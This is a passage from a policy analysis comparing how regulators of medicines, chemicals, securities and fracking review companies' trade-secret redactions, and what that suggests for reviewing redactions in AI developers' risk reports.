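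California used the same kind of format but made disclosure compulsory. Companies must give the state every ingredient, even those they claim as trade secrets, and the public sees the unlinked lists. Underhill and colleagues found proprietary claims on only eight of California's 2,253 forms (0.4%), compared with 86% in Texas. The eight were for offshore wells or jobs that began before the new rules applied.

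A comparison with one state is not a controlled experiment, and California's wells may need different chemicals, but geology is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Companies elsewhere kept claiming secrecy because they could, though much of it was probably unnecessary once they could hide which products contained which chemicals.

### Claims made, rejected and withdrawn

The share of documents that contain a secrecy claim is the easiest figure to find but the weakest evidence of excessive claims. Suppose each form lists 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has a 10% chance of being a real secret, independently of the others. If companies claimed only real secrets, 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, of forms would still contain at least one claim. The rate on FracFocus in 2022 was almost exactly the same, so a rate that high could arise without a single false claim. The Environmental Defense Fund was right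 in 2012 to call high rates a red flag and not proof of abuse.

A rejection is better evidence, because someone has examined the claim and found that it failed a test. But the rejection rate depends on the test and who applies it, as EPA's rising denials show, and on which claims the regulator reviews. EMA's 76% is unusually informative because the agency ruled on every proposal, whereas EPA before 2016 reviewed only a few claims, which it selected itself.

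Companies also withdraw claims when someone questions them, and it is tempting to treat that as a confession. Let V be the value of keeping the information secret, w the chance of winning the dispute and C the cost of defending the claim. A company that cares only about money defends the claim if

w × V > C.

Suppose it costs $30,000 to defend a trade-secret claim. A company with a real secret worth $20,000 will drop its claim even if it is certain to win. A company for which hiding an embarrassing test result is worth $5 million will defend its claim with only a 10% chance of winning, because the expected gain is $500,000. Challenges therefore first remove the claims worth least to companies, which are not always the unjustified ones.

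| Information | Who checks the claim | When | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 2016–17 | EMA, every proposal | Before publication | 76% of proposed redactions rejected |
| Chemicals, around 2005 | EPA, about 14 claims a year | After filing | Nearly all challenged claims withdrawn |
| Chemicals, 2016–25 | EPA, chemical identities and a sample of other claims | After filing | At least part of the claim denied in 39% of decided cases |
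| Contracts, 2014–18 | SEC staff, every request | Before the redaction became final | One request denied, 1% withdrawn, 11% narrowed |
| Contracts since 2019 | SEC staff, selected filings | After publication | No comparable rejection rate |
| Fracturing, most states | Almost nobody | Rarely | No rejection rate; 87.5% of forms withheld something in 2022 |

When officials reviewed companies' secrecy claims in bulk, they found that between about an eighth and three-quarters were too broad or lacked adequate support. None of these rates can be assumed to hold for AI, but they make it hard to believe that such claims are nearly always justified.

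### What would carry over to AI risk reports

AI risk reports have most in common with the medicines reports. In both, a company writes a long technical document about the safety of its own product, which it knows far better than its readers do. Some of the secrets in AI reports also resemble the redactions EMA most often accepted, which covered detailed methods and future plans. METR found none of Anthropic's five redactions in March 2026 wholly unjustified, but it was not applying EMA's rule that a poorly justified claim fails.

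The state AI laws look more like the SEC's system since 2019, because developers can redact information without an official's prior approval. If developers behave like listed companies, they will redact more than they would if they needed approval, and some of the extra redactions will cover real trade secrets.

#### Giving reasons

EMA's experience suggests that the state laws' duty to explain redactions will achieve little on its own. Drug companies knew an official would read their reasons, and 216 of the 454 reasons they gave were still inadequate. A developer that expects no one to read its explanation has even less incentive to write a good one.

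These cases don't show what effect requiring reasons for secrecy claims would have without a reviewer, because the 2016 chemicals reform introduced requirements for reasons, review and expiry together, and the SEC removed all three for most contracts in 2019. A written reason may be useful mainly because it gives a reviewer something specific to reject.

Hattingh thinks that in AI law, a public-interest exception matters more than a procedure for contesting redactions. EMA has both, but it cited the public interest in only 57 of its 345 rejections (17%). Most of the excessive claims failed because the information was already public or the company had not justified its claim. An ordinary review would catch those claims, even if the reviewer had no power to publish real trade secrets.

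The exception for the harder cases has precedents. Hattingh notes that California law already denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and that Pennsylvania can require disclosure of trade secrets about storage tanks when public health or safety is at stake.

#### Reviewing before or after publication

There are so few leading AI developers that a regulator could review every redaction. If six developers each published four risk reports a year with ten redactions in each, that would be 240 redactions a year, about half the number EMA handled in its first year. EPA's backlog comes from thousands of chemicals, and AI regulators would not face a comparable backlog soon.

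However, each AI redaction might take longer to judge. EMA has long experience with what drug companies keep secret, and its staff can check a claim against the published literature. State officials have much less experience with AI training.

A 120-day wait like EMA's would also harm an AI risk report more than a clinical one, because developers replace their models so quickly. It would be better to publish the redacted version immediately and later restore any passages whose redaction the regulator rejects. The developer would keep the redacted passages secret during the review, as chemical companies do, so the regulator would need a short deadline and enough staff to meet it.

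#### Expiry

A claim about a chemical can reasonably last ten years, because a company may sell the chemical for decades, but ten years is much too long for most commercial facts about AI. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* doubted that rough figures more than a year old needed protection.

A one-year term with a right to renew would suit AI better and reduce the regulator's work. If developers renewed only 30% of the 240 redactions, officials would have 72 to reconsider, and the other 168 would become public without a dispute. Each renewal should require a new reason, since developers might otherwise renew everything automatically. States should set the term before developers hand over their secrets, because developers could claim that a later change was a taking of property and seek compensation.

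Under the old SEC system, confidentiality also lasted for a fixed term, and companies had to reapply to extend it. The SEC dropped both the fixed terms and advance approval in 2019, although it could have kept one without the other.

#### Hiding the link and not the fact

FracFocus's format could work for some AI secrets. If a developer worries that a rival would copy its best method of drawing out a model's abilities for a particular test, it could list all the methods it used and all the tests it ran without saying which method went with which test. Readers would know that the work was thorough, and the rival would learn much less. Experience with FracFocus suggests that the state would have to require the fuller disclosure, not just offer a safer format.

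When the EPA lets a company hide a chemical's identity, it gives the chemical a permanent code and publishes a generic name. A developer that keeps a safety test secret could do the same. If "Biology test 7" appeared in three reports, readers could follow the scores over time without seeing the questions. Readers could also see when a developer had stopped using a test on which its models did badly.

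#### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference with AI safety information is that it could be misused. The claims in all four industries were mainly about money, and when a regulator wrongly rejects one, the company bears most of the loss. If a regulator wrongly published a method for making a virus, other people could die. EMA's 76% is therefore almost no evidence of how many public-safety redactions in AI reports are excessive.

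The remedies would have to change as well. A regulator can reasonably publish the text when a developer gives a poor reason for a commercial redaction, but if the redaction hides a laboratory protocol, the regulator should ask for a better reason and read the protocol itself. For the same reason, when a public-safety redaction expires, the regulator should review it again rather than release the text automatically.

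Developers could exploit this difference by labeling a commercial secret a safety risk. A reviewer would have to check the label before deciding which rules applied, and a developer that deliberately mislabeled information should lose the benefit of the doubt for its other redactions.

Having so few AI developers also makes the results harder to publish. EPA can report thousands of denials without embarrassing any particular company. If an AI regulator reported that it had rejected 30 of 40 redactions in one quarter, readers could probably guess which companies had made them. That may be useful, since the fear of publicity would discourage weak claims, but developers would resist giving a regulator that power.

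Finally, drug regulators know what a clinical report should contain. EMA sometimes refused a company's final documents because pages were missing. AI risk reports have no settled list of contents, so a regulator would need to write one before ruling on redactions. Otherwise, developers could follow the Janssen official's advice.
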